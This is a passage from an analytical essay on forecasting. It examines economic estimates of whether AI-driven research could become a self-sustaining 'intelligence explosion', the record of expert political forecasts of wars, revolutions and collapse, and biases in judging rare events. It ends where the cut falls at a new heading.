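Nine economists and other researchers have since tried to calculate how strong the feedback is. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when AI progress would keep speeding up even if the number of human researchers and the supply of computing power stopped growing. They call this self-sustaining acceleration, and reserve "intelligence explosion" for capabilities that reach infinity in finite time, like the hyperbola for ship size. In their model, acceleration sustains itself if:

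return to research × research gain per index point × index points per unit of efficiency > 1

"Efficiency" here means how little computing power developers need to train a model of a given ability. The return to research is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that both have tripled every year, which makes the return 1. They also estimate that Epoch AI's index rises by 6.5 points each time efficiency grows by a factor of about 2.7 (one unit in natural logarithms). The condition therefore holds if each extra index point raises research productivity by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%.

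Between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's best public models gained 16 points on the index, and the company's engineers reported that AI had made them four times as productive. From these figures, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual gain was about 9% a point, compounded. A gain of 15% a point would have made the engineers more than nine times as productive. The engineers probably also overestimated their gain, so Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain itself.

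That conclusion is fragile, because 9% is an average over a period in which AI became much more useful. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, the current figure would be about 19%, above the threshold. The threshold is also uncertain. The economists cite one estimate that efficiency grows tenfold a year, which would lower the threshold in their formula to about 7%. Faster growth in research effort would raise it, and OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power used to run coding agents grew 100-fold in six months. Two of the economists work at METR, which calls the calibration "very loose" in a note on the paper (METR, 2026) and says that a long, rapid acceleration can't be ruled out.

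The technology writer Ramez Naam is more sceptical. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, he estimates that the feedback would have to be five to ten times as strong to sustain itself, whereas the figures from Cunningham and colleagues imply that it would have to be less than twice as strong. Different assumptions about AI's effect on researchers are enough to produce a gap this large. In METR's survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. A 1.4-fold gain over the same 16 points would be only 2% a point, a seventh of what the model requires. Naam adds that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be the next to do so.

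The feedback could also start strongly and then fade. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of software that already runs at 50% of its maximum efficiency, which can only double in efficiency however good the AI working on it is. Experiments also need computing power, and some new methods may help only in larger training runs. The feedback may also work only for tasks with easily checked answers. In that case, there would be further surprises in mathematics and programming scores but little change in the economy.

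The NanoGPT speedrun, in which programmers compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible, provides a detailed public record of how this kind of research advances. The Decoder reports that 82 improvements made training 33 times as fast, an average of about 4% each. METR estimated that each percentage point took people roughly 16 hours, most of it spent on ideas that failed. AI agents had made only small contributions when METR tested six models on the task in 2026.

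### The evidence from inside the companies

Twenty-two authors, including Geoffrey Hinton and senior figures from OpenAI and Anthropic, published *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* in September 2026. They argue that governments should prepare for an intelligence explosion, which they define as years of progress compressed into months or less. According to the summary on the website of GovAI, a research organisation, the paper points out that only thousands of people work on the most advanced AI, while copies of an AI system could add the equivalent of millions more. The paper describes its evidence as preliminary, mixed and sometimes indirect, according to Diario TI's *Un informe analiza los riesgos de que la IA acelere su propio*. The authors also accept that hardware limits, hard-to-automate tasks and diminishing returns could slow or prevent an explosion, as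 InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026) reports.

In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam disputes the value of so many copies. He argues that more agents working in parallel finish a large number of problems sooner but add little ability to solve harder ones. He acknowledges that there is less experimental data than he would like. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result may be a counterexample, since many people attribute it to a large group of agents.

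The paper cites Anthropic's report that AI completed 26% of its internal research and development in August 2026 with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. That share rose quickly, but it doesn't measure how much faster research became. Even if AI did that 26% instantly, research would be only about 1.35 times as fast. OpenAI's usage figures have a similar weakness because they measure what goes into research rather than what it produces. A chart reproduced by Willison shows the median OpenAI researcher's daily spending on coding agents rising from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August.

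METR has since studied progress at Anthropic more directly, using internal information. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, summarises the findings. METR estimates that capabilities have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution probably explains most of the difference. The public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos followed by a return to the old rate of progress. The unreleased models make a faster rate look more likely, because the gap between capabilities and the old trend keeps growing.

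This is stronger evidence of acceleration than the companies' figures on use, but outsiders can't fully check it because Anthropic removed some key findings and the analysis of bottlenecks from the published version. AI companies have also been adding staff and computing power, so a doubled rate doesn't show that the feedback is self-sustaining, meaning that progress would keep speeding up without more of either.

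The report led several forecasters to expect powerful AI sooner. According to Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time*, they include the AI Futures Project and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who now expects very rapid progress soon. Mowshowitz agrees that forecasts should move earlier but worries that some people are overreacting.

### What would count as an explosion

Nobody has yet scored a forecast of an intelligence explosion. The pilot study has the clearest test, which uses "effective compute", a combination of a model's computing power and the efficiency of its methods. If a new model uses twice the computing power and its methods are twice as efficient, effective compute has grown fourfold. The forecast comes true if effective compute grows by at least as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from 2018 through 2023.

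Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year and that methods have become about three times as efficient each year. Together, these imply combined growth of 12 to 15 times a year, or at least three million times over six years. Achieving the same growth in two years would require growth of at least 1,700 times a year. If training compute kept growing at its usual rate, methods would have to become more than 400 times as efficient every year.

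The answer could still depend on the measure. If Anthropic's pace is twice the pace after early 2024, which was 1.9 times the earlier pace, the index is rising nearly four times as fast as it did before early 2024, which seems to pass a test of threefold acceleration. But at 6.5 points per unit of efficiency, a rise of 30 points a year corresponds to only about 100-fold annual growth in effective compute. The pilot avoids relying on any single index by having a hypothetical panel of experts judge whether two models are equally capable, so someone would have to assemble a real panel to score the forecast.

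Showing that acceleration is self-sustaining would require seeing progress keep speeding up while staff and computing power stay flat. A shortage of chips or a legal limit on computing power could create those conditions. Measuring the result would take tests that are still hard enough for the models, and METR's longest tasks are already too short.

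## Forecasts of wars, revolutions and collapse

Political experts have tended to forecast more upheaval than occurs, yet several of the largest upheavals of the past fifty years surprised almost all of them. The best-known evidence that experts forecast too much upheaval comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who began collecting political forecasts in the mid-1980s and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). He asked 284 specialists for probabilities on subjects such as the stability of multi-ethnic states, growth in emerging markets and the risk of war. *Forecasting tournaments* (2014) puts the total at about 29,000 predictions. Other accounts give about 82,000, probably because most questions offered three outcomes and each needed its own probability.

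The experts overestimated the probability that the status quo would change. According to LeCompte's review of *Expert Political Judgment*, the error was larger for specialists than for "dilettantes", educated professionals forecasting outside their own field. The experts were also overconfident. Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton that events they were 90% sure of happened about 70% of the time. In the later tournament for the US intelligence community, untrained forecasters gave change about twice the probability they should have.

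Tetlock and Gardner's *Superforecasting* showed that experts struggled to beat well-informed outsiders and had trouble beating simple base rates on changes of leader, policy and economic indicators. The most famous summary of the book, quoted in Life Itself's *Notes on Tetlock and Gardner's Superforecasting*, is that the average expert was about as accurate as a dart-throwing chimpanzee. This overstates the result because, as Tetlock and colleagues have since pointed out, the book didn't show that experts were no better than chance.

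### Foxes and hedgehogs

Some experts consistently forecast better than others, and how they thought mattered more than what they believed. Tetlock divided them into foxes and hedgehogs, after the Greek poet Archilochus, who wrote that the fox knows many things but the hedgehog knows one big thing. Hedgehogs explain most events with a single theory, such as one about free markets, socialism or approaching environmental ruin, while foxes combine many smaller ideas and distrust all of them.

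Foxes forecast more accurately than hedgehogs, mainly because hedgehogs expected even more change than foxes did. Hedgehogs did especially badly on long-range questions in their own field. A plausible reason is that someone with one theory of why a state must fail can fit most news about that state into it, and a specialist follows more of that news. Even the foxes only just beat the rule "always predict no change".

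The two types also learned differently from their mistakes. Tetlock compared how far experts changed their minds with how far they should have according to Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. Suppose an expert is 80% sure of a theory, and then something happens that had a 20% chance under the theory and a 60% chance under its rival. The odds on the theory should fall from 4:1 to 4:3, so the expert's confidence should drop to about 57%. When events went against them, foxes moved 59% of the prescribed distance, which in this example would leave them about 66% sure. Hedgehogs moved only 19% of it and would still be about 76% sure. When events went their way, however, hedgehogs moved 80% of the distance and foxes 60%.

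Tetlock rescored the forecasts to give extra credit for the rare bold ones that came true, which hedgehogs could argue they deserve, and partial credit for near misses. According to LeCompte, no reasonable reward for boldness closed the gap between hedgehogs and foxes, and credit for near misses closed it only when the credit was implausibly large.

### Nuclear weapons and borders over 25 years

Most of the forecasts in the book covered five years or less. Tetlock said in the Knowledge at Wharton interview that people expect too much change in the short term and too little in the long term. The 2024 study of forecasts from 1988 and 1997 provides a partial check on this claim, because it scores forecasts that look up to 25 years ahead.

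Thirteen people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 estimated how likely each country on a list was to declare that it had nuclear weapons, and to prove it with a test, within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about secession and changes to borders. Tetlock and colleagues left out countries such as Iceland, where change was too unlikely to be worth asking about. Over 25 years, change occurred in 12% of the nuclear questions and 23% of the border questions.

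On average, the 25-year forecasts were six percentage points too high for nuclear weapons and three points too low for borders. Tetlock's remark about the long term therefore fits borders but not nuclear weapons. The answer scale, which rose in steps of ten points, may partly explain why the border forecasts were too low. Participants who thought a probability was closer to zero than to 10% had to enter zero, and 65% of all answers were zeros.

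Specialists made better forecasts than non-specialists about nuclear weapons, but not about borders. On the 25-year nuclear questions, specialists had a Brier score of 0.05 (lower is better) and non-specialists 0.08. A rule that gave every country the true base rate, which nobody could have known in advance, scored 0.10. On borders, both groups scored 0.15 and the base-rate rule 0.17. The next table uses the study's counts for all three periods and leaves out forecasts of exactly 50%.

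| Forecasters | Share of actual changes given more than 50% | Share of forecasts above 50% that were false alarms |
|---|---:|---:|
| Nuclear weapons, specialists | 74% | 23% |
| Nuclear weapons, others | 41% | 45% |
| Borders, specialists | 37% | 24% |
| Borders, others | 34% | 27% |

Tetlock and colleagues expected specialists to exaggerate the dangers they study, because their careers benefit from those dangers. But the nuclear specialists predicted more of the real cases and raised fewer false alarms. One of them wrote in 1997 that India and Pakistan were about to declare themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea would do so in five to ten years. India and Pakistan tested weapons the next year, and North Korea did in 2006.

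But those three countries account for every nuclear success in the table, and only 15 of the participants were nuclear specialists. The study is therefore good evidence that some long-range political forecasts can be accurate, but poor evidence of how many are. Tetlock and colleagues concede that they chose slow-moving subjects to give the forecasters a chance of success, and that the period was calm. They suggest that specialists did better on nuclear weapons because the engineering behind a bomb is well understood, while no comparable science explains when a region will secede.

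The 1997 group also forecast whether anyone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 25 years. Specialists gave this an average chance of 11%, and the others gave 18%. Nobody did, so the specialists scored better. This is weak evidence about the true risk, because even if it was 18%, there was an 82% chance that no attack would happen. If there had been an attack, the specialists would have scored worse than the others.

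### Collapses that did not come when expected

In 1997 the CIA convened a panel of government and outside experts on North Korea's future, and most of them doubted that the regime could last more than five years. The economy was collapsing, and famine was killing at least hundreds of thousands of people. Anyone who expected the regime to fall that soon had little reason to expect it to build a nuclear bomb. But the Kim family still rules in 2026. A government can survive economic ruin if its army stays loyal and foreign food arrives, as happened in North Korea.

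The regime's survival doesn't by itself refute a forecast that it would probably collapse. But a better-than-even chance of collapse within five years means a risk of at least 13% a year. If the risk had stayed at that level, the regime would have had about a 2% chance of lasting until now.

In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the biologist Paul Ehrlich wrote that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s whatever anyone did. Famines in Bangladesh, Ethiopia, Cambodia and elsewhere killed a few million that decade. New varieties of wheat and rice were already raising harvests when the book came out, and India's wheat crop grew from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to 20 million in 1970. In 1990 Paul and Anne Ehrlich replied that at least 200 million people had died of hunger and related diseases since 1968. That figure covers two decades instead of one and includes deaths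 from disease, so it does not measure what the book forecast.

Tetlock's experts defended their failed forecasts in similar ways. LeCompte lists seven defences, including that the event nearly happened, that the forecast was right but the timing was wrong, and that it was better to err on the side of caution. The defence about timing can be partly true. In 1970 the Soviet dissident Andrei Amalrik published an essay asking whether the Soviet Union would survive until 1984. It broke up seven years after that date, though not because of the war with China that he had expected. However, forecasters can always use this defence if their forecast has no deadline.

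Some forecasts of civil war in the United States are easier to check than others. Igor Panarin, a Russian political scientist, gave roughly even odds that the country would break into six parts in the summer of 2010, and it did not. In 2017 the journalist Thomas Ricks asked a group of national security specialists for the chance of a civil war in the next 10 to 15 years. Their answers ranged from 5% to 95%, with a consensus of about 35%. The earliest of those deadlines is in 2027. No such war has begun as of October 2026, but it is hard to say what would count as one. Keith Mines, a diplomat who put the chance at 60%, meant large-scale violence that rejects political authority and requires the National Guard. Researchers who compile conflict data usually call a conflict a war only if it causes at least 1,000 battle deaths in a year. A riot could meet Mines's definition with far fewer deaths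 than that.

Political scientist Barbara Walter's *How Civil Wars Start* (2022) is more cautious than many of its readers assumed. Walter argued that the United States had recently shown two warning signs, a partly democratic government and parties that divide along ethnic or religious lines. She put the risk of civil war in countries with both at just under 4% a year. Even if that figure is right for the United States, civil war is unlikely in any given year, and four years without one are weak evidence against the figure.

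### Collapse forecasts that have defenders

*The Limits to Growth* (1972), a report by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, used a computer model to connect population, industry, food, resources and pollution. In the standard run, which assumed no major change in policy, industrial output and population grow until some time in the 21st century and then fall steeply. The report also illustrated how long known reserves would last if consumption kept growing, and in that calculation oil and several metals ran out before 2000. Critics often cite those dates as failed predictions, but they were not part of the forecast of collapse.

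Defenders of *The Limits to Growth* have compared its model with later data. Graham Turner, an Australian researcher, found in 2008 that thirty years of data had closely followed the model's standard run. In 2021 Gaya Herrington compared newer data with four scenarios from a later version of the model. The two that fitted best were one in which pollution causes a collapse and one in which new technology softens the decline. In both, growth stops within a decade or two of her study.

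The forecast fits the data, but this tests its least controversial part, since many people who never expected a collapse would also have forecast growing population and output. The scenarios rise together for decades and separate only around 2020, so earlier data can hardly distinguish collapse from a gentle levelling-off. The forecast's distinctive claim is the downturn, which data from the 2020s and 2030s will confirm or refute.

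Peter Turchin's forecast has proved more accurate. Turchin, who applies mathematical models to history, wrote in *Nature* in 2010 that the coming decade was likely to bring growing political instability in the United States and western Europe. He pointed to stagnant wages, rising public debt and a surplus of graduates competing for elite positions, and noted that American violence had peaked around 1870, 1920 and 1970. In 2020 he and Andrey Korotayev checked the forecast against an international archive of political events and found that anti-government demonstrations and riots had increased sharply in the United States, Britain and several other western European countries.

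Turchin correctly predicted that unrest would rise, and few other forecasters in this section got even the direction right. But he gave no probability, set no threshold for how much unrest would count, and judged the result himself. An increase in demonstrations is also much less severe than revolution or civil war. The result supports his claim that pressure was building, but doesn't show that his model can predict how far unrest will go.

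### Upheavals that took experts by surprise

On the last day of 1977 President Carter called Iran an island of stability. In August 1978, after months of protests, the CIA judged that the country was not in a revolutionary or even a "prerevolutionary" situation. In September the Defense Intelligence Agency expected the shah to stay in power another ten years, but he fled in January 1979.

The revolutions of 1989 surprised even the people who took part in them. In January of that year, East Germany's leader, Erich Honecker, said the Berlin Wall could still be standing in fifty or a hundred years, and it opened in November. A few months later, a polling institute asked East Germans whether, a year before the revolution, they had expected it. Only 5% said yes, 18% said yes but not so fast, and 76% said it had taken them completely by surprise. People usually exaggerate what they foresaw, so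 the true share who expected it was probably even lower.

In December 2010 a Tunisian street vendor set himself on fire after officials confiscated his goods. Protests drove Tunisia's president from power within a month and then spread to Egypt. On 25 January 2011 Hillary Clinton, the US secretary of state, said that the Egyptian government was stable. President Mubarak resigned 17 days later. Gregory Gause, a specialist on the region, admitted in *Foreign Affairs* that he and his colleagues had spent years explaining why Arab governments lasted so long, and had assumed that the armies would stay loyal. Their work implied that these governments would survive, which was correct in most of those years.

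Early judgements about Covid-19 also leaned toward the status quo. Zucker, in *Against "Nothing Ever Happens"*, recalls that on 31 January 2020 the news site Vox asked in a post whether the outbreak would be a deadly pandemic and answered "No." BuzzFeed and *The Washington Post* told readers to worry more about flu. A week after the Vox post, Vox reporter Kelsey Piper did better by stressing how little anyone knew, but the bad outcome she described was tens of thousands of deaths, and the virus killed millions.

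Zucker argues that "nothing ever happens" is a reasonable default for ordinary questions, but that experts cling to it too long when a situation has no close precedent. COVID-19 did have precedents, though. Influenza had caused pandemics in 1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009, or about one every 25 to 30 years. That gives a base rate of 3% or 4% for a random year, and the chance must be much higher when a new virus is already passing between people in several countries. Those who pointed out that the United States had only a few cases were using the current number as their forecast while cases were multiplying. Zucker's examples are also ones that aged badly. Nobody collects the similar headlines about MERS, a related virus that appeared in 2012, although their reassurance turned out to be right for most of the world.

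### How hidden discontent becomes a revolution

In *Now Out of Never* (1991), an article about eastern Europe, the economist Timur Kuran proposed an explanation of why revolutions in particular come as a surprise. It starts from the observation that many people who want change under a repressive government pretend to be content, because they could lose a job or go to prison for speaking out. Kuran calls this preference falsification.

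People also dislike pretending to support a regime they oppose. Speaking out becomes less dangerous as more people do it, because the police can't arrest everyone. Each person therefore has a threshold, the share of the population that must be in open opposition before he or she will join. The threshold is low for someone who hates the regime or finds it hard to lie, and high for someone who is content or frightened. Nobody can see another person's threshold, and people may not know their own until they have to decide whether to join.

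Kuran illustrates the consequences with societies of ten people. The table shows two of them, with each person's threshold as a percentage of the population.

| Person | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Society A | 0 | 20 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 100 |
| Society B | 0 | 20 | 30 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 100 |

In both societies, person 1 protests whatever anyone else does, so open opposition stands at 10%. Person 2 would protest only if opposition reached 20%, and so stays silent. Everyone after person 2 stays silent too, so the two governments look equally secure.

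Suppose that an official insults person 2, whose threshold drops from 20 to 10. In society A, person 2 joins and opposition rises to 20%. That is enough for person 3 to join, which raises opposition to 30%, enough for person 4. This continues until nine of the ten are in the streets and only person 10 still supports the government. In society B, person 2 also joins, but person 3 needs 30%, so opposition stops at 20% and the government survives.

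The two societies differ only in one person's threshold, by ten points. The average citizen is hardly angrier in A than in B, and the shock is the same in both. To predict the revolution, an observer who knew that the official had insulted person 2 would still have needed to know what person 3 would do. Better intelligence about the opposition wouldn't have helped either, because the opposition was one person until the last moment.

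This also explains why revolutions look inevitable afterwards. Once the old government has gone, it is dangerous to have supported it, so people who were fairly content the year before have a reason to say that they had been suffering in silence, and historians collect their testimony.

East Germany resembled society A. The Monday demonstrations in Leipzig grew from about 70,000 people on 9 October 1989 to several times as many within a few weeks, as each crowd made the next one safer to join. But the shock was large and public. Mikhail Gorbachev had made it increasingly clear that Soviet troops would no longer rescue the governments of eastern Europe, which lowered almost everyone's threshold at once. A forecaster who believed him had good reason to raise the probability of revolution in 1989, even if the month was unpredictable.

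A more basic objection is that the theory can accommodate any outcome, because thresholds can be observed only when people act. Observers can conclude afterward that they were looking at society A if the government fell and society B if it survived. Researchers can partly measure hidden discontent, however. In a list experiment, half the respondents see a list of three politicians, for example, and the other half see the same list with one name added. Everyone reports only how many of the politicians they support, so no individual answer reveals anything about the added name. The difference between the two averages is the share who support that politician. Timothy Frye and colleagues used this method in Russia in early 2015 and concluded that Vladimir Putin's true support was within ten points of the 80% or more that ordinary polls reported. A large gap would have been a warning, but the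 method doesn't measure what it would take for people to stop hiding their opinions.

### Too many alarms, and still a surprise

Forecasters can expect too many upheavals overall and still be surprised by each one that happens. Suppose each of 150 countries has a 2% chance of a major upheaval in a given year. The expected number is three, and at least one upheaval occurs in about 95% of years. A forecaster who gives every country a 10% chance expects 15, which is five times too many. Yet the same forecaster is surprised when an upheaval occurs in a particular country, because they gave that country a 90% chance of avoiding one.

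Lowering the forecast to the correct figure of 2% for every country improves the forecaster's Brier score from 0.026 to just under 0.020. It also makes each upheaval that does occur more surprising, because the forecaster had given it only a one-in-fifty chance.

Knowledge of particular countries helps forecasters only to a limited extent. Suppose a skilled forecaster can identify 15 countries with a 10% risk of upheaval in a given year, while the other 135 each have a risk of about 1%. The expected total is still about three upheavals a year. A forecast of 10% is correct for the 15 countries, though it would be far too high for the average country. Even so, each of the 15 has a 90% chance of no upheaval that year, and about half of all upheavals will occur in countries that the forecaster had correctly rated low-risk.

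Lists of famous failures, including the cases above, therefore can't establish which way forecasters err. Someone who starts with revolutions that happened will always find earlier forecasts below 100% and conclude that experts are complacent, while someone who starts with predictions of collapse and looks up what followed will conclude that experts are alarmist. Only questions chosen before the outcomes are known can show the direction of the error. On such questions, forecasters have mostly expected too much change, although the border forecasts from 1997 are an exception.

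### What conflict models can do

Statistical models are also used to sort countries into higher and lower risk, as the skilled forecaster in the example does. The Political Instability Task Force, a group of academics that the CIA began funding in 1994, published the best-known model. In *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (2010), Jack Goldstone and colleagues tried to separate countries about to suffer civil war or democratic collapse from those that would stay stable. They tested dozens of variables and kept four: the type of government, infant mortality, armed conflict in at least four neighbouring countries, and official discrimination against minorities. Partial democracies with bitterly divided factions were at much greater risk than full democracies or full dictatorships.

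With data from 1955 to 2003, the model classified more than 80% of cases correctly two years ahead. But upheavals are rare, so most of the countries a model like this flags will remain stable. If three of 150 countries have an upheaval each year, a model that is right 80% of the time will flag 2.4 of the three on average, along with 20% of the 147 stable countries, or about 29. Only about one in 13 of the 32 flagged countries will have an upheaval, so an official who treats each flag as a prediction of collapse will be wrong more than 90% of the time. The list is still useful, because a flagged country is about 15 times as likely to have an upheaval as an unflagged one.

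A well-calibrated model will rarely give any country more than a 50% chance of civil war. In 2010 Michael Ward, Brian Greenhill and Kristin Bakke re-examined an influential statistical model of civil war and found that it gave none of the 107 outbreaks in its data a probability above 50%. The model's variables were statistically significant, which shows that they are related to civil war but not that they can predict it.

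Newer systems forecast more often and in more detail. ViEWS, a project of Uppsala University and the Peace Research Institute Oslo, publishes monthly forecasts of deaths from armed conflict in each country, up to three years ahead. For Africa and the Middle East, it also publishes forecasts for squares about 55 kilometres across. In a competition ViEWS organised, teams forecast changes in the level of violence in Africa between October 2020 and March 2021. Paola Vesco and colleagues (2022) found that a combination of the entries did better than the average entry, as also happens when human forecasts are combined.

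Such systems are accurate mostly because wars tend to continue. Suppose 30 of 150 countries are in conflict this year, and next year three of those conflicts end and three begin elsewhere. A rule that copies this year's list would be right about 144 of the 150 countries, or 96%, and would identify 27 of the 30 in conflict, but it would miss all three new conflicts. A model's accuracy means little unless it beats this rule, and overall accuracy does not show whether the model can predict new conflicts.

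In 2011, Håvard Hegre, who leads ViEWS, and colleagues used a model to project armed conflict in every country from 2010 to 2050. They later compared the first nine years of projections with what happened. The model had ranked countries well overall, and did best for poor countries with a recent history of war. It did worse in places such as the Middle East, where the Arab uprisings turned into wars in countries that had looked fairly stable.

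The same model has also been wrong about the general direction so far. It projected that the share of countries with an internal conflict would fall from about 15% in 2009 to 7% by 2050. Instead, the number of armed conflicts involving a state rose to 61 in 2024, the most since 1946, according to Uppsala's own count. The forecast of too little conflict came from a statistical model, not from a person defending a theory or trying to impress an audience. The model was fitted to data from decades when conflict was declining, and the base rate then changed.

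Outbreaks of conflict are hardest to forecast in countries that have long been at peace. Hannes Mueller and Christopher Rauh call this the hard problem of conflict prediction, because these countries lack the best predictor, recent violence. In a 2022 article, they used the subjects of more than four million newspaper articles to make forecasts, and found that changes in what newspapers cover give some warning of an outbreak. The forecasts are imprecise, with many false alarms for each outbreak. Mueller and Rauh argue that the forecasts can still be worth acting on, because preventing one war saves enough money to pay for a good deal of prevention work in countries where no war was coming.

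## How people and betting markets judge rare events

Forecasters who expect too many upheavals may be making errors that have little to do with politics. People tend to think an unlikely event more probable when someone describes it in detail or divides it into several scenarios. However, they also underestimate how quickly a small yearly risk adds up, which makes their estimates for long periods too low. Betting market prices also overstate the chances of many unlikely outcomes, although in theory the markets should correct such errors because anyone who spots one can make money from it.

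### Detail and scenarios

The probability that two things both happen can't be higher than the probability that one of them does. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, showed that people often break this rule, an error known as the conjunction fallacy. One of their experiments used 115 professional forecasters at a conference in 1982. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983. A second group estimated the chance that this would happen and that the Soviet Union would also invade Poland. The average estimate was 0.14% in the first group and 0.47% in the second.

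The invasion is only one of many ways a break could have happened, so adding it should have lowered the estimate, but the estimate more than tripled. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that a specific case can be easier to imagine than the broader category it belongs to. Forecasters asked only about the break had to think of a reason for it, while those asked the longer question were given one.

Each forecaster saw only one version, so none of them contradicted themselves, and the inconsistency appears only when the two groups are compared. This also means the results aren't open to an objection critics have raised to similar experiments, that people who see both versions take the shorter one to exclude the added detail, as if it read "a break without an invasion".

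Dividing an event into parts, which psychologists call unpacking, has a similar effect. In 1994 Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler asked students how likely it was that a randomly chosen death had a natural cause, and the average answer was 58%. Other students gave separate figures for heart disease, cancer and all other natural causes, and these added up to 73%. Unpacking can greatly inflate the estimated probability of a rare event. Suppose a government could fall in four ways, each with a 2% chance. Someone who estimates each at 5% ends up with a total of 20% instead of 8%.

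Tetlock found the same error among the experts in *Expert Political Judgment*. He had them work through scenarios for the future of Japan and of Canada, including Quebec's secession. After they had considered many scenarios in detail, their probabilities for mutually exclusive outcomes added up to well over 100%. Foxes, who were usually the better forecasters, made this error more than hedgehogs did. They were more willing to imagine different futures, and they raised the probability of each one they imagined without lowering the rest enough.

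Forcing the answers to add up to 100% removes the contradiction but not necessarily the bias. Craig Fox and Robert Clemen found in 2005 that people then tend towards giving every option an equal share, which raises the estimates for the least likely ones. Zucker cites a Metaculus question that divides the future of AI into five scenarios. Forecasters gave 12% to the one in which AI systems hostile or indifferent to people cause human extinction. An equal share would be 20%, so the format may have raised that figure. Nobody knows by how much, because the same people didn't also answer a yes-or-no question.

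### Small risks over long periods

If an event has the same probability *f* in every period, and the periods are independent, the chance that it happens at least once in *T* periods is:

P = 1 − (1 − *f*)^*T*

The term (1 − *f*) is the chance of getting through one period without the event, and raising it to the power of *T* gives the chance of getting through all *T* periods. Tetlock and colleagues use the example of a 1% yearly risk of nuclear war. The chance of avoiding war for a century is 0.99 to the power of 100, or 36.6%, so the chance of at least one war is 63.4%.

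People who don't use the formula tend to either add the yearly risks or average them. For a 1% yearly risk over a century, adding gives 100%, which is too high, and averaging gives 1%, which would make a century no more dangerous than a year. People come close to the second answer when they judge a situation by how dangerous it seems and give much the same number whatever the period, though few would defend that answer if they saw it written down.

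The experts who made forecasts in 1988 and 1997 did give higher probabilities for longer periods, but the increases were generally too small. On average, probabilities rose by four percentage points between the 5-year and 10-year forecasts and by eight points between the 10-year and 25-year ones. Tetlock and colleagues used the formula to calculate what each 5-year forecast implied for the longer periods. Most forecasts that started at 10% or more rose by less than the formula implied. The nuclear specialists, who were also the most accurate group, came closest to it.

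The same study allows a rough check on forecasts of nuclear war. The next table compares the average forecasts from 1997 with what the 10-year figure implies if the yearly risk stays constant.

| Period | Specialists' forecast | Constant risk | Others' forecast | Constant risk |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 years | 5% | 5% | 13% | 13% |
| 25 years | 11% | 12% | 18% | 29% |
| 50 years | 29% | 23% | 30% | 50% |
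| 100 years | 40% | 40% | 42% | 75% |

The specialists' forecasts fit a steady risk of about 0.5% a year. The other forecasters gave more than twice the specialists' risk for the first ten years but almost the same risk for the century, as we would expect if they adjusted too little for the longer period. But disagreement among them could explain much of this pattern. If half of them had given 0% for the first ten years and the other half 26%, and each had assumed a constant yearly risk, their average for the century would be only 48%. Some may also have believed that the danger was greatest in the years just after the Cold War.

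The formula can overstate a long-term risk if the forecaster isn't sure of the yearly figure. Suppose the risk of war is equally likely to be 0.1% or 1.9% a year, which averages 1%. The chance of war within a century is 10% at the lower rate and 85% at the higher, for an average of 47%. Applying the formula to the average rate of 1% gives 63%. The longer the world goes without a war, the more likely the lower rate is to be right.

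Errors about probability and about time can also cancel out. If the true risk of an upheaval is 2% a year, its chance is about 10% over five years and 40% over 25. A forecaster who says 20% for five years and 40% for 25 doubles the short-term risk, then adjusts too little for the longer period, so the long-term forecast is right by accident. Someone who starts with the correct 10% and adjusts equally little will give a 25-year forecast that is far too low. This may partly explain why Tetlock thinks people expect too much change in the short term and too little in the long term.

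### Percentages and odds

When people estimate the probability of very unlikely events, the answer format can matter more than what they know. In the 2022 tournament on threats to humanity, the median expert gave a 6% probability of human extinction by 2100 and the median superforecaster gave 1%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. The institute also surveyed the public, and a reader of the announcement pointed out that estimates of extinction risk fell by a factor of about a million when it asked for odds ("1 in so many") instead of a percentage. A drop that large would turn 5% into one in 20 million.

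A likely explanation is that many people think extinction is possible but extremely unlikely, have no number in mind, and choose one that looks small on the scale they are given. On a percentage scale, that might be 1%. People mostly see odds used for lotteries and lightning strikes, so a small chance expressed as odds might be one in a million. Another reader suspected that the examples of very rare events in the odds question had lowered the answers more than the odds format had, so the survey may not isolate the effect of the format.

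An employee of the institute, replying in a personal capacity, expected the tournament's participants to be less affected than the public, because most of the experts had already formed a view of the risks and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. That is plausible, but the effect on the public was so large that even a much weaker one would matter. If asking for odds lowered the superforecasters' answers by a factor of only 1,000, their 1% would become one in 100,000.

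Averaging people's answers doesn't remove the rounding error. Suppose 100 people believe an event has a one-in-a-million chance, but the form accepts only whole percentages. If 90 of them enter 0 and ten enter 1, the average is 0.1%, a thousand times too high. A coarse scale can also hide a risk. In the 1997 study, forecasters had to round many small chances down to zero, and compounding those zeros over any number of years still gives zero. Estimates of very small probabilities from different surveys are therefore hard to compare unless the surveys used the same format.

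### What unlikely outcomes cost

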